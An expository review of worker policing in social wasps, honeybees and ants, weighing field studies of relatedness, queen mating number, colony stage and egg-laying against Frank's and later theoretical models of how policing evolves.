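Comparing colonies of one species removes most differences in ancestry and way of life, but it tests a more demanding prediction. Policing will vary with the queen's number of mates only if workers can detect differences in that number and adjust their behaviour. Workers that can't do this might still evolve to police because queens of their species usually mate with many males.

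Foster and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that saxon wasps (*Dolichovespula saxonica*) police more in colonies with more fathers. Some queens of this species mate once and others two or three times. Ratnieks and colleagues describe nine British colonies in which workers' sons were rarer where workers were less related to each other. The researchers observed egg-laying in four of these colonies in glass-sided boxes, and workers laid a large share of the male eggs in all four. In the three colonies with more than one father, workers' sons made up a significantly smaller share of the adult males than of the eggs, which indicates policing. In the fourth, where the queen had mated once, the share stayed the same.

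These observations cover the males' development from egg to adult, so they are better evidence of policing than parentage alone. But only one of the four colonies had a singly mated queen, so the contrast could be due to something else about that colony.

Bonckaert and colleagues repeated the study with 23 colonies from the Danish island of Zealand, 11 of which still had a queen. Workers' sons made up 33 per cent of the adult males in those 11 colonies. Bonckaert and colleagues estimated that workers had laid between 61 and 74 per cent of the male eggs, based on the number of workers with active ovaries and the usual laying rates of queens and workers. More than half of the worker-laid eggs must therefore have disappeared, though this method does not show whether queens or workers ate them.

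Neither the share of males that were workers' sons nor the estimated share of eggs eaten was significantly correlated with mating number or relatedness. Workers' sons averaged 40 per cent of the males in the eight colonies with multiply mated queens and 17 per cent in the three with singly mated queens, which is the opposite of the pattern expected from relatedness.

What did matter was how far the colony had developed. Bonckaert and colleagues measured this as the area of comb already built, divided by the area expected in a finished nest. Sorting their 11 colonies by stage shows how closely the share of workers' sons followed it:

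| Proportion of nest completed | Mating numbers | Males that are workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51–0.64 | 1.00, 1.00, 2.75 | 0–4% |
| 0.71–0.78 | 2.00, 2.77, 2.84, 2.85 | 31–49% |
| 0.87–1.00 | 1.00, 1.54, 1.60, 2.95 | 42–64% |

Two of the three colonies with singly mated queens were still young and had no workers' sons. The third was nearly complete, and half of its males were workers' sons. The highest share, 64 per cent, was in a finished nest whose queen had the highest mating number in the sample.

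The share of workers' sons also varied within the nest, averaging 57 per cent of the males in the small cells at the top but 10 per cent in the large cells below, where the colony also rears new queens. The British study did not control for colony age or cell size. If its multiply mated colonies were younger, or if more of their males came from large cells, workers' sons would have made up a smaller share of the males in those colonies even if mating number had no effect. Bonckaert and colleagues think this may explain the earlier result, though they allow that British and Danish wasps might behave differently.

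Colony stage affects policing differently in different species. Saxon wasps seem to eat a larger share of worker-laid eggs early in the season, whereas in the carpenter ant that Moore and Liebig studied, workers start to destroy them only as the colony grows. In either case, comparing colonies of different ages can produce a false link between mating number and policing, or hide a real one.

Bonckaert and colleagues calculate that their Danish study had a 96 per cent chance of finding a correlation of 0.82, the figure from the British colonies. With only 11 colonies, the chance of finding a correlation of 0.4 would have been about one in three. When they pooled the Danish and British data, the correlation between relatedness and the share of workers' sons was −0.02 across 20 colonies. The evidence is therefore strong against a large effect but weaker against a modest one.

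One would also expect relatedness to have only a modest effect in this species. Among the Danish queens that mated more than once, the average mating number was 2.08, so a worker gained less than 0.01 in relatedness for each nephew replaced by a brother. The corresponding British average was 1.74, at which a worker would still lose about 0.02. A worker whose mother mated only once loses 0.125. Saxon wasps therefore allow a comparison between colonies where relatedness clearly opposes policing and colonies where it hardly matters, but it favours policing in few of their colonies.

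Saxon wasp workers may also be unable to tell how many times their mother mated. A likely clue is the mixture of waxy chemicals on their nestmates' bodies, which can differ between daughters of different fathers. Bonckaert and colleagues could use these chemicals to tell such daughters apart in six of the eight colonies with more than one father. But the overall variety of the chemicals was no greater in colonies with more fathers, so a worker could not have used it to judge how many times her mother had mated.

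Hammond and Keller discuss four ant species in which relatedness varies between colonies but workers' production of males does not follow it as predicted. In three of these, colonies do adjust the sex ratio of their young as relatedness predicts. Workers in those three species can evidently respond to differences in relatedness, so lack of information does not explain the negative results on male production.

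Red wasp workers do not adjust their policing to the number of fathers either. Of the two filmed colonies, one had a mating number of 3.03, so relatedness favoured policing, and the other had 1.72, so relatedness opposed it. Workers ate 4 of 15 worker-laid eggs in the first and 4 of 13 in the second. Across the 13 colonies with genetic data on males, relatedness had no significant effect on the share of males that were workers' sons.

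Bonckaert and colleagues conclude that workers generally respond to the average relatedness in their population over evolutionary time, and seldom to the relatedness in their own colony. This would reconcile the negative results within species with the trend between species. It also means support for the narrow claim comes mostly from comparisons between species, where the effects of mating number are hardest to separate from those of other differences.

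### Killing the queen

The same relatedness values can be used to predict when workers benefit from killing their queen. Annual colonies die at the end of the season whether or not the queen is alive. Late in the season, workers can benefit from killing her if the mating number is below two, because nephews then replace less closely related brothers. If the mating number is above two, this replacement lowers a worker's relatedness to the males, although she might still gain by having more sons of her own.

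Ratnieks and colleagues report that the share of queenless nests during the reproductive stage averages 50 per cent in six *Dolichovespula* species but 3 per cent in two *Vespula* species with higher mating numbers. Deaths from old age would produce the opposite difference, because *Vespula* colonies have a longer season. The hornet is again an exception, with 14 per cent of nests queenless despite its low mating number. A missing queen is only indirect evidence that workers killed her, and the two genera also differ in colony size.

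Bonckaert and colleagues also worked out how many times the missing queens of the Danish saxon wasps had mated, which allows a rough check within one species. The queen was missing from six of the nine colonies where she had mated once, and from six of the 14 where she had mated more than once. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few colonies, one this large could easily occur by chance.

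### Did policing come before multiple mating?

A trend across species does not alone show which trait influenced the other, but establishing which evolved first can help. Stürup and colleagues cite 2008 work by Hughes and colleagues, which concluded that queens originally mated once and that multiple mating evolved only after workers had permanently lost the ability to mate. By then, lower relatedness could no longer lead workers to leave and found their own colonies, though they could still lay male eggs.

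Stürup and colleagues also discuss why queens began to mate with more males. The best-supported explanation is that a genetically varied workforce resists disease better and divides its work more efficiently. Multiple mating also reduces conflict between the queen and her workers over who produces the males, but this can favour further matings only under very specific conditions. Worker policing is therefore probably not why queens began to mate with more males, though it could have evolved as a consequence.

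If multiple mating evolved first, the change in relatedness could have started worker policing. If policing evolved first, in colonies with one singly mated queen, it must originally have had some other benefit, and multiple mating can only have helped to maintain it.

In vespine wasps, policing may be older than multiple mating. Hornets branched off before *Dolichovespula* and *Vespula* separated, and they police even though their queens mate with few males. Hammond and Keller argue that in the simplest history, the common ancestor already policed and *Dolichovespula* later lost or reduced the behaviour. Workers would then already have been eating each other's eggs when multiple mating evolved in *Vespula*.

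This reconstruction is plausible but uncertain. If the ancestor policed, a single loss in *Dolichovespula* explains the broad difference between the three groups. If it did not, policing must have evolved twice, in hornets and in *Vespula*. The first history requires only one fewer change, and the count treats policing as either present or absent, although its extent varies. Workers of several *Dolichovespula* species eat some worker-laid eggs, and red wasp workers eat fewer than their relatives do.

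The living honeybee species that biologists have studied have both multiple mating and worker policing, so comparing them cannot show which evolved first. Singly mated bumblebees also police, which hints that policing came first, but they could have evolved it separately.

In the largest recent analysis of ants, *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compared workers' reproductive abilities across 546 species, but not whether workers police. They infer that workers of the ancestral ant could probably mate and lay both male and female eggs, but hardly reproduced while a queen was present. If that ancestor's queens mated once, something other than low relatedness already kept its workers from breeding. This could have been policing, aggression by the queen or restraint by the workers themselves.

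Turner and colleagues also find that larger colonies favoured the loss of workers' ability to reproduce, and estimate that complete sterility evolved about 17 times. If workers cannot lay eggs, there is nothing to police, so large colonies might have few workers' sons however many fathers they have. Hammond and Keller found no effect of colony size on workers' sons, but they excluded species whose workers have no ovaries, so they could not have detected an effect that works through complete sterility.

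If policing came first, it may have made multiple mating easier to sustain. Without policing, workers in colonies with extra fathers should evolve over many generations to lay more, and the colony would lose their labour. Thorough policing prevents most of this loss. The loss would develop too slowly to discourage a queen from taking extra mates at first, but lineages that already policed might have kept multiple mating more often than those that did not. The two traits would then occur together even if mating number had never caused policing to evolve.

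Close relatives of the red wasp could help separate these possibilities, because they have small colonies but seem to differ in how they treat laying workers. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory* cites observations that workers of the blackjacket and the forest yellowjacket lay eggs while the queen is alive. In a third species, *Vespula atropilosa*, observers saw no workers laying in three colonies with a queen, and reported that workers killed nestmates that laid. If queens of this third species mate more often than queens of the other two, relatedness could explain why its workers are so much less tolerant, without any large difference in colony size. If they do not, some other benefit must explain it.

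## Does relatedness act on egg-laying directly or through policing?

Even if low relatedness leads to policing, policing may not be what stops workers from laying. Relatedness could affect laying by two routes that work in opposite directions:

- higher relatedness → more voluntary altruism → fewer laying workers
- higher relatedness → less policing → more laying workers

Wenseleers and colleagues derived a prediction for each route in 2004. In colonies with a queen, species with more effective policing should have fewer laying workers. In colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops, so higher relatedness should mean fewer laying workers. They suggested testing the second prediction on vespine wasps, which differ greatly in relatedness but live similarly. In 2006, Ratnieks and Wenseleers tested both predictions on nine wasp species and the honeybee.

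### Measuring policing and laying

They chose these ten species because no others had data on relatedness, policing and the proportion of workers that lay. They defined the effectiveness of policing as

1 − (survival of worker-laid eggs)/(survival of queen-laid eggs).

In honeybee trials, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.67 per cent) survived for a day, compared with 45 per cent of queen-laid eggs. Many eggs die when researchers move them, so the survival of queen-laid eggs serves as the baseline. Measured against it, policing was 98.5 per cent effective.

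The second method compares the parentage of male eggs with that of adult males. In the saxon wasp, workers laid 81 per cent of the male eggs, or 4.2 for each one the queen laid, but had only 0.53 adult sons for each adult son of the queen. A worker-laid egg was thus about an eighth as likely as a queen-laid one to become an adult, which makes policing 87.5 per cent effective. Both methods were possible in four species and gave similar results, so the researchers averaged the two estimates.

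Workers were counted as laying if dissection showed that their largest developing egg was at least half the size of a mature one, though some of them may not have been ready to lay. *Worker policing in the German wasp Vespula germanica* (Bonckaert, Vuerinckx and colleagues, 2008) reports that 16 of 1,008 workers met this standard, but only three had a nearly full-sized egg.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Who polices | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, queen present | Workers laying, queen absent |
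|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | Workers | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | Workers | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | Workers | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | Both | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | Both | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | Both | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | Workers | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
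| Median wasp (*Dolichovespula media*) | 0.71 | Queen | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Norwegian wasp (*D. norwegica*) | 0.71 | Both | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | Both | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

### The effect of losing the queen

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers lay eggs where policing is more effective, and more lay where relatedness is higher. The second result is the opposite of what voluntary altruism predicts. In queenless colonies, fewer workers lay where relatedness is higher, as voluntary altruism predicts.

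| Relationship | Published correlation | Correlation from the percentages above |
|---|---|---|
| Policing and laying, queen present | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Relatedness and laying, queen present | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Relatedness and policing | −0.60 | −0.44 |
| Relatedness and laying, queen absent | −0.79 | −0.79 |

The two columns differ because the published values for the second and third relationships use logarithms. Adding 1 to the percentage of laying workers and then taking the logarithm reproduces 0.82. Subtracting the percentage effectiveness of policing from 101 and then taking the logarithm reproduces −0.60. With plain percentages, neither relationship is statistically significant. The reversal after the queen's death appears on both scales.

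The reversal is the best evidence that relatedness acts by two routes, because most other explanations would not make the relationship change direction. Honeybee workers lay the least of all ten species while the queen is alive and the most after she is gone. If low relatedness simply went with being less able to lay, they would lay less than other species' workers in both cases. The researchers also checked whether a large size difference between queens and workers could explain who lays. Size difference had almost no correlation with worker laying in queenless colonies (−0.09), and the correlation of −0.60 in colonies with a queen was not quite significant.

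Comparisons between queenless colonies and colonies with a queen of the same species suggest that policing causes the difference in worker egg-laying. In the four species whose policing is at least 98 per cent effective, the share of workers that lay is 4 to 500 times as high in queenless colonies. In the other six, it is 0.8 to 2.2 times as high. These comparisons hold constant species traits such as body size and ancestry. But they do not rule out that the queen's scent suppresses laying, if the scent happens to be strongest in the species with the most thorough policing.

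Laying in queenless colonies also seems to result from competition between workers. Wenseleers and colleagues note that queenless wasps and honeybees often put several eggs in one cell, although a cell can hold only one male. The colony therefore has more laying workers than it needs.

Fewer workers usually lay eggs than the simplest version of their model (*h* = 1) predicts. In the honeybee, the proportion is about half the predicted 70 per cent.

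Setting *h* to 3 in the model, so that each laying worker does more damage, is enough to remove most of the gap between predicted and observed values. The predictions for nine of the ten species are then within eight percentage points of the observed values. These predictions range from 44 per cent in the honeybee to 12 per cent in the median and Norwegian wasps. The exception is the paper wasp, for which the model predicts 10 per cent and the observed value is 26.

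However, *h* = 3 may exaggerate the damage. It implies that a colony in which 20 per cent of workers lay produces about half as much as one in which none do. Queenless colonies of the prairie yellowjacket, a close relative of the red wasp, produce 74 per cent as much as colonies with a queen. So the model is better at explaining why laying falls as relatedness rises than at explaining how many workers lay.

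### Separating the two routes

In colonies with a queen, the correlation between relatedness and egg-laying combines any direct effect of relatedness with its effect through policing. A regression can separate the two by estimating the effect of relatedness among species with equally effective policing, and the effect of policing among species with equal relatedness. The published study did not include this regression, so the estimates below are new calculations from the ten-species table.

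All the effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of −0.85 for policing means that laying is 0.85 standard deviations lower when policing is one standard deviation more effective. Multiplying this effect by the correlation between relatedness and policing gives the effect of relatedness through policing. The direct effect and the effect through policing add up to the overall correlation between relatedness and laying, apart from rounding.

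| Scale and species | Effect of policing | Direct effect of relatedness | Effect of relatedness through policing | Overall correlation of relatedness with laying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages, all ten | −0.85 | +0.22 | +0.38 | 0.59 |
| Percentages, no paper wasp | −0.58 | +0.48 | +0.15 | 0.64 |
| Logarithms, all ten | −0.31 | +0.70 | +0.19 | 0.89 |
| Logarithms, no honeybee | −0.85 | +0.16 | +0.56 | 0.73 |

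The effect of policing is negative in every row, as the enforcement view predicts, but its size depends on the scale and on one or two unusual species. Most of the overall effect of relatedness passes through policing on the percentage scale, whereas most of it is direct on the logarithmic scale unless one leaves out the honeybee.

The honeybee has a large influence on a logarithmic scale because very few of its workers lay. The difference between 0.07 per cent in the honeybee and 1 per cent in the common wasp is less than one percentage point, but it is a factor of 14, larger than the factor of 12 between the common wasp and the saxon wasp. The honeybee's measured policing is slightly less effective than the common wasp's, so the regression attributes the difference to the honeybee's low relatedness. The figure of 0.07 per cent is also based on only about seven bees out of 10,634. Adding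 1 to each percentage before taking logarithms reduces the honeybee's influence and changes the coefficients for all ten species from −0.31 and +0.70 to −0.61 and +0.45.

The paper wasp has a similar influence on the percentage scale, and its numbers are uncertain too. In 2004, Wenseleers and colleagues reported that 14 per cent of its workers laid eggs in colonies with a queen, exactly what their model predicts without policing. The 2006 figure, from 125 workers in 11 colonies, is 32 per cent, and the estimated effectiveness of policing is 41 per cent. The species therefore no longer confirms the model as neatly as it seemed to. Replacing 32 with 14 in the table weakens the correlation between policing and laying from −0.94 to −0.76, and changes the coefficients on percentages to −0.56 and +0.45.

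### Why the direct effect is not negative

If altruism is voluntary, relatedness should have a negative direct effect on egg-laying. Among species with equally effective policing, fewer workers should lay where relatedness is higher. None of the regressions shows this. In the regression on percentages with all ten species, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from about −0.05 to 0.49, which is compatible with a slight negative effect but not a strong one.

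This does not refute the direct route, because the regression assumes, unlike the 2004 model, that relatedness has the same effect at every level of policing. The model predicts that without policing, far more workers should lay in a honeybee colony than in one whose queen mated once, but that with near-perfect policing, none should lay in either. The direct effect should therefore be visible only where policing is weak. Policing is more than 87 per cent effective in eight of the ten species, and the other two, the red wasp and the paper wasp, differ too much in policing for a fair comparison. Queenless colonies provide a better test of the direct effect, which is negative there.

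Errors in measuring policing could also produce a positive coefficient. If relatedness is correlated with the true effectiveness of policing, some of the effect of policing will be attributed to relatedness in the regression. The length of a trial alone can greatly change the measured effectiveness. In the German wasp, 9 of 114 worker-laid eggs and 60 of 114 queen-laid eggs remained after one day, which gives an effectiveness of 85 per cent. After two days no worker-laid eggs remained, so the table lists 100 per cent. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because Bonckaert and colleagues estimate that workers of this species lay 58 per cent of the male eggs but produce only 0.44 per cent of the adult males, which implies that policing is 99.7 per cent effective. The trials on the other wasps lasted 16 or 24 hours, so some may have missed later policing.

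The model also seems to overestimate how strongly policing deters workers in small nests. A tree wasp colony has about 76 workers, and the queen lays about 4.8 times as many eggs as a laying worker, 38 per cent of them male. With *h* = 1, no worker should benefit from laying if policing is more than 91 per cent effective. With *h* = 3, the value that suits queenless colonies, the threshold should be 74 per cent. Policing is 92 per cent effective, which exceeds both thresholds, yet 9 per cent of the workers have active ovaries.

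One possible reason is that these workers have evolved to prepare for the loss of their queen. About half of *Dolichovespula* nests are queenless in the reproductive stage, and a worker whose ovaries are already active can start producing sons as soon as policing stops. Workers gain more from killing a queen that has mated with few males, so high relatedness could also increase laying in this way. Data from the ten species are not enough to test this idea, but it would explain a positive coefficient without implying that kin selection has failed.

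In theory, the direct effect can also be positive in special cases. Davies and Gardner show that higher relatedness works against sterility if sterile workers make the colony less efficient, because the harm then falls on closer relatives. This is unlikely to apply to these wasps because their laying workers do little work.

### Ten species and few independent changes

Nine of the ten species belong to one family of wasps, so they are not independent data points. The researchers repeated the analysis on differences between neighbouring branches of the evolutionary tree, and all four relationships remained. The tree provides nine such differences, but three matter far more than the rest: the honeybee against the wasps, the paper wasp against the other wasps, and the red wasp against the common and German wasps.

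The correlation between relatedness and policing is the weakest of the four. Its published *p*-value is 0.03 with or without the correction for ancestry, but both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only a result in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.07 and 0.06. One-tailed tests are defensible for a prediction made in advance, but they make weak evidence look stronger. The correlation also weakens to −0.26 when calculated on percentages without the paper wasp.

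The measure also combines policing by queens and by workers, although the relatedness argument applies only to workers. Policing is at least 98 per cent effective in the four species where workers do all of it, and less than 95 per cent effective in the six where the queen takes part. Bonckaert and colleagues suggest that this is because one queen has difficulty watching a whole nest. Three of the four species policed only by workers have low relatedness, but the fourth, the hornet, does not.

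Colony size is hard to separate from both relatedness and policing. Honeybees and the common and German wasps have the lowest relatedness and the largest colonies, and only their workers police. Bourke predicted in 1999 that a smaller share of workers would lay eggs in large colonies. The 2004 model predicts the opposite at any given level of policing, because workers in a large colony compete to produce sons mainly with each other rather than with the queen. Wenseleers and colleagues reconcile the two predictions by noting that species with large colonies also police more effectively.

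Percentages make the difference between small and large colonies look greater than counts do. In a honeybee colony of 35,000, 0.07 per cent is about 25 workers. In a Norwegian wasp colony of 59, 8 per cent is about five. The share of workers that lay is therefore more than a hundred times higher in the wasp, but the honeybee colony has about five times as many laying workers.

### Does policing reduce laying, or laying reduce policing?

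A correlation between policing and laying does not show which causes the other. If many workers lay, they might produce eggs faster than their nestmates can eat them, which would lower the measured effectiveness of policing. Workers competing to lay might also spend less time inspecting cells.

Colony age can produce the same pattern without any evolutionary response. In the 11 Danish saxon wasp colonies with a queen, Bonckaert and colleagues found that more workers had active ovaries in colonies closer to completing their nests (correlation 0.77). Nestmates also ate a smaller estimated share of worker-laid eggs in these colonies (correlation below −0.83). They caution that laying workers in young colonies might lay more slowly, which would bias the second result. If the second result is correct, a species sampled late in the season would appear to have both more laying workers and weaker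 policing.

When the colonies were collected affects the queenless figures too. The honeybee value was measured 31 days after researchers removed the queen, when laying was at its peak. Wild wasp colonies found without a queen may have lost her more recently, which would have given their workers less time to develop eggs. The correlation between relatedness and laying in queenless colonies does not depend on the honeybee alone, since it is −0.67 without the honeybee and −0.95 without the paper wasp.

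A more direct test would change how much workers police while leaving the queen in place, but it would have to run for many generations if workers' restraint from laying is an evolved response. Workers respond immediately to losing the queen only because they can detect her absence and have evolved to start laying when policing stops.

### Later data

Two later studies by Bonckaert and colleagues update rows of the table. One found a relatedness of 0.42 in German wasps in Belgium, slightly below the earlier 0.46. The other, of saxon wasps in Denmark, put relatedness at 0.59 and policing at between 76 and 88 per cent, and found active ovaries in 6.5 per cent of workers in colonies with a queen. Using these figures, with the midpoint of 82 per cent for policing in saxon wasps, leaves the coefficients on percentages at −0.85 and +0.22.

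The Danish wasps also allow a test within one species. In colonies without a queen, 8.2 per cent of workers had active ovaries, about the same as in colonies with one, and the share did not depend on relatedness in either kind of colony. The reversal seen across species therefore did not appear among these colonies, and their policing did not vary with mating number either.

Data from four more wasp species weaken the correlation between relatedness and laying. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* gives the share of workers with active ovaries in each species, all in colonies with a queen. In two Asian hornets, *Vespa ducalis* and *V. mandarinia*, queens mate about once, so relatedness is close to 0.75, but no workers had active ovaries. In *D. arenaria*, relatedness is 0.71 and 6 per cent of workers had active ovaries. In *Vespula maculifrons*, the figures are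 0.32 and 2 per cent.

Adding these four species to the ten reduces the correlation between relatedness and laying from 0.82 to 0.37, and it is no longer significant. The positive correlation depends partly on which wasps researchers had studied for policing. Adding them does not affect the link between policing and laying, because nobody had measured how effective policing is in the two Asian hornets. These hornets fit the enforcement view if their workers police as thoroughly as European hornets do, but if the workers do not police, high relatedness may be restraining them directly.

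The ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus* may be an example of direct restraint. Its queens mate once, and its workers refrain from laying but do not police (work cited in Dijkstra et al. 2010). Both facts are consistent with kin selection, because relatedness in such a colony selects against policing and also increases the inclusive fitness that workers lose by neglecting the brood. However, the 2004 model with *h* = 1 predicts that about 14 per cent of workers should lay in a large colony like this. If fewer do, either laying must harm the colony more than the simplest model assumes, or something other than egg-eating must discourage it.

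## Can policing evolve without relatedness?

A worker that lays no eggs can pass on her genes only through relatives, so she would gain nothing by policing a nest of strangers. But if animals breed for themselves and policing makes their group more productive, they get a share of the extra output whether or not anyone else in the group is related to them. If this direct benefit outweighs the disadvantages of policing, policing does not always depend on kin selection.

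Most theory on this question starts from Frank's model of competition for a common resource, published in a short note in 1995. Some readers misunderstood the model, and *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank 1996) explained why low relatedness helps policing to spread.

### Frank's model

If one member's competitiveness is *z* and the group's average is *Z*, that member's success is

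(*z*/*Z*)(1 − *Z*).

The first factor is the member's share of the resource. The second is how much of the resource remains after competition has destroyed part of it, for example when animals overgraze a pasture or destroy each other's eggs.

Suppose a gene makes its carrier slightly more competitive. Relatives tend to share the gene, so the group's average rises by *r* times as much, where *r* is the carrier's relatedness to the whole group, including itself. For each small unit of extra competitiveness, the carrier's share grows by a fraction (1 − *r*)/*Z* and the group's output shrinks by a fraction *r*/(1 − *Z*). These changes balance when *Z* is 1 − *r*, and each member's success is then *r*.

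Policing is a second trait. A member that invests an amount *a* in policing loses a fraction *ca* of its success, where *c* is the cost of policing. The group's average investment is the fraction of competition that policing suppresses, and members share the resource equally wherever competition is suppressed. When the trait is rare, only the carrier and its relatives police, so the group's average is *ra*. The carrier's success is then

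(1 − *ca*)[1 − (1 − *ra*)(1 − *r*)].

For small investments this is greater than *r*, the success of everyone else, when *r* < 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 0.25, policing should therefore spread at any relatedness below 0.75. Take a group with *r* = 0.1 and a rare member that invests 0.1. Without policing, competition is 0.9 and each member's success is 0.1. The group's average policing is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which lowers competition to 0.891 and raises output to 0.109. The policing member pays 2.5 per cent of its success and is left with 0.975 × 0.109 = 0.106, about 6 per cent more than it would have had. The same investment has different effects at other levels of relatedness:

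| Relatedness to the group (*r*) | Competition without policing | Success without policing | Success of a rare policing member | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.106 | +6.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.512 | +2.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.886 | −1.5% |

The cost is 2.5 per cent in every row, but the benefit shrinks as relatedness rises and leaves less competition to suppress.

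Once policing can spread, selection in this model increases it until it suppresses almost all competition. The members' underlying competitiveness also rises, towards (1 − *r*)/(*r*(1 − *c*)). In the example with *r* = 0.1, it goes from 0.9 to 12. If policing then stopped, the group would collapse, which Frank compares to bringing a deep-sea fish, with its high internal pressure, to the surface.

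The insect models predict that thorough policing leads to fewer laying workers, because policing in these models does not reduce the harm done by a laying worker's idleness. In Frank's basic model, by contrast, policing reduces the benefits and the damage of competition equally, so it gives nobody a reason to compete less. When he assumed that competing also reduces an individual's own fitness, competitiveness often rose at first, then fell as policing became thorough, because most of the effort was wasted.

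### Two reasons why low relatedness favours policing

In honeybees, policing replaces nephews with brothers, so it can benefit workers even if the colony's output stays the same. Frank's model has no such difference between kinds of young. Low relatedness matters in the model only because more output is lost without policing, so policing can recover more.

Adding unrelated queens to a colony would weaken the honeybee mechanism, but in Frank's model it would lower *r*, making competition worse and policing more worthwhile. The negative correlation between relatedness and policing in wasps and honeybees is compatible with both mechanisms, so it alone cannot show which is responsible.

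Neither mechanism explains policing in a colony of clones. With *r* = 1, Frank's model predicts no competition, and so nothing to police. The clonal ants that attack egg-laying nestmates must benefit in some other way, such as by keeping the number of brood manageable.

### Groups of strangers

In Frank's model, *r* is not zero even when all members of a group are unrelated. Each of *N* members makes up 1/*N* of the group, so anything that benefits the group returns at least that share to the individual responsible. Frank writes

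*r* = 1/*N* + *r*\*,

where *r*\* is the part due to related neighbours. If individuals join groups at random, *r*\* is zero and *r* is 1/*N*. He adds that for groups much smaller than the whole population, it "does not make any sense" to consider *r* = 0.

Ten strangers therefore have an *r* of 0.1, as in the first row of the table. Policing spreads among them because the policing member's share of the group's extra output exceeds what it loses by policing, and none of this benefit comes through kin. In a group of ten with an *r* of 0.5, the member's own share accounts for 0.1 and its relatives for 0.4, so most of the benefit comes through kin.

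This is an exception, at least in theory, to the broad claim that policing evolves through its effects on relatives. It applies to animals that breed and can benefit from their own policing, so it does not help explain policing by honeybee workers, almost none of which have any sons.

### What if policing costs the same everywhere?

In Frank's model, a member that polices loses a fraction of its own success, so it loses very little in absolute terms when competition has already ruined the group. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, removed this assumption and found that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

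A simple change to Frank's model, though not the one they analysed in full, shows why. Suppose that policing costs an amount *ca* whatever the state of the group. The benefit is still *r*(1 − *r*)*a*, so a small investment in policing pays only if

*r*(1 − *r*) > *c*.

Policing has little competition to suppress when relatedness is high. When relatedness is low, there is plenty of competition, but the policing member and its relatives receive too little of the benefit for selection to favor policing.

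| Cost (*c*) | Policing spreads in Frank's model if | Policing spreads with a fixed cost if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | *r* is below 0.99 | *r* is between 0.01 and 0.99 |
| 0.10 | *r* is below 0.90 | *r* is between 0.11 and 0.89 |
| 0.20 | *r* is below 0.80 | *r* is between 0.28 and 0.72 |
| 0.25 | *r* is below 0.75 | never |

The difference is greatest for strangers. In Frank's model, larger groups of strangers favour policing because their *r* is lower. With a fixed cost of 0.1, however, policing can spread only in groups of up to eight strangers, and with a cost of 0.01, only in groups of up to 98. In a colony the size of a honeybee's, members' own 1/*N* shares could not favour policing unless its cost were almost zero.

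El Mouden and colleagues likewise find that large groups disfavour policing. Competition between relatives also disfavours it, because a more productive group gains less if its extra young compete mainly with each other. They also question the assumption that policing recovers everything the group loses to selfishness. If it recovers only part, full policing does not evolve. Policing also persists more easily once it is common than it spreads when rare. A species might therefore police today under conditions in which policing could not have begun, which makes it harder to infer the origin of policing from living species.

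Policing can still spread if some members lose little by policing. Frank extended his model to groups whose members differ in strength or resources, and found that small differences between members can lead to large differences in how much they police. In his example, half of the members have 7.5 per cent more resources than average, half have 7.5 per cent less, and *c* is 0.1. The stronger half police twice as much as the average, and the weaker half do not police at all. After subtracting what members lose by policing, all are equally successful.

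Pigtailed macaques fit this prediction, since a few powerful males break up other animals' fights. *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011) describes an experiment in which Flack and colleagues removed these males and aggression increased. The males had a large effect on the group although they intervened fairly rarely. The experiment did not vary relatedness, so it supports the idea that strong individuals police but does not support any particular account of how kinship affects them.

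### Relatedness can help policing and hinder punishment

Frank's result, that low relatedness favours policing, combines two opposite effects. *The evolution of competition and policing* separates these effects with a genetic model of families. In the model, one gene affects how strongly offspring compete and another affects how much they police. The model compares full siblings (relatedness 0.5) with half siblings (0.25). The families are diploid, so these values differ from those for ants, bees and wasps.

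If we hold competition at a level *z*, the model's condition for a gene that slightly increases policing to spread from rarity is approximately

*c* < *rz*/(1 − *z*).

Higher relatedness makes this easier to satisfy. But competition also evolves, and it settles at a higher level among half siblings:

| | Full siblings | Half siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which policing spreads, if competition is 0.5 in both | 0.50 | 0.25 |
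| Level of competition that evolves without policing | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Highest cost at which policing spreads at that level | 0.50 | 0.75 |

At the same level of competition, full siblings can sustain policing that reduces the fitness of those that police by twice as much as half siblings can sustain. When the level of competition also evolves, the result reverses, because half siblings compete more, which more than offsets their lower relatedness. In terms of group selection, families with more police do better than other families, but within each family, individuals that police do worse than those that don't. Selection among families is about twice as strong for full siblings as for half siblings.

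From this, the paper concludes that policing "is not an alternative to kin-group selection", disputing the common view that it is a separate force for cooperation. The argument is convincing for families but less so for partnerships between species, to which the paper also applies it, because every group in the model is a family. Frank's groups of unrelated individuals differ by chance in how many police they contain, so selection can favour those with more.

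The model is also a reason to be cautious when comparing species. Police and free-riders can coexist stably until a suitable new mutation appears. The population may need a long series of mutations in the right order to reach the level of policing that Frank predicts, and some species may never reach it.

Policing in Frank's model simply makes the division of resources fairer, but punishment harms its target, so an animal that attacks a selfish relative also damages its own inclusive fitness. Gardner and West (2004), in *Cooperation and punishment, especially in humans*, find that relatedness directly disfavours punishment for this reason. For punishment to evolve, individuals that punish more readily must receive more cooperation. This can happen even among strangers, if others cooperate more with individuals that are likely to punish them.

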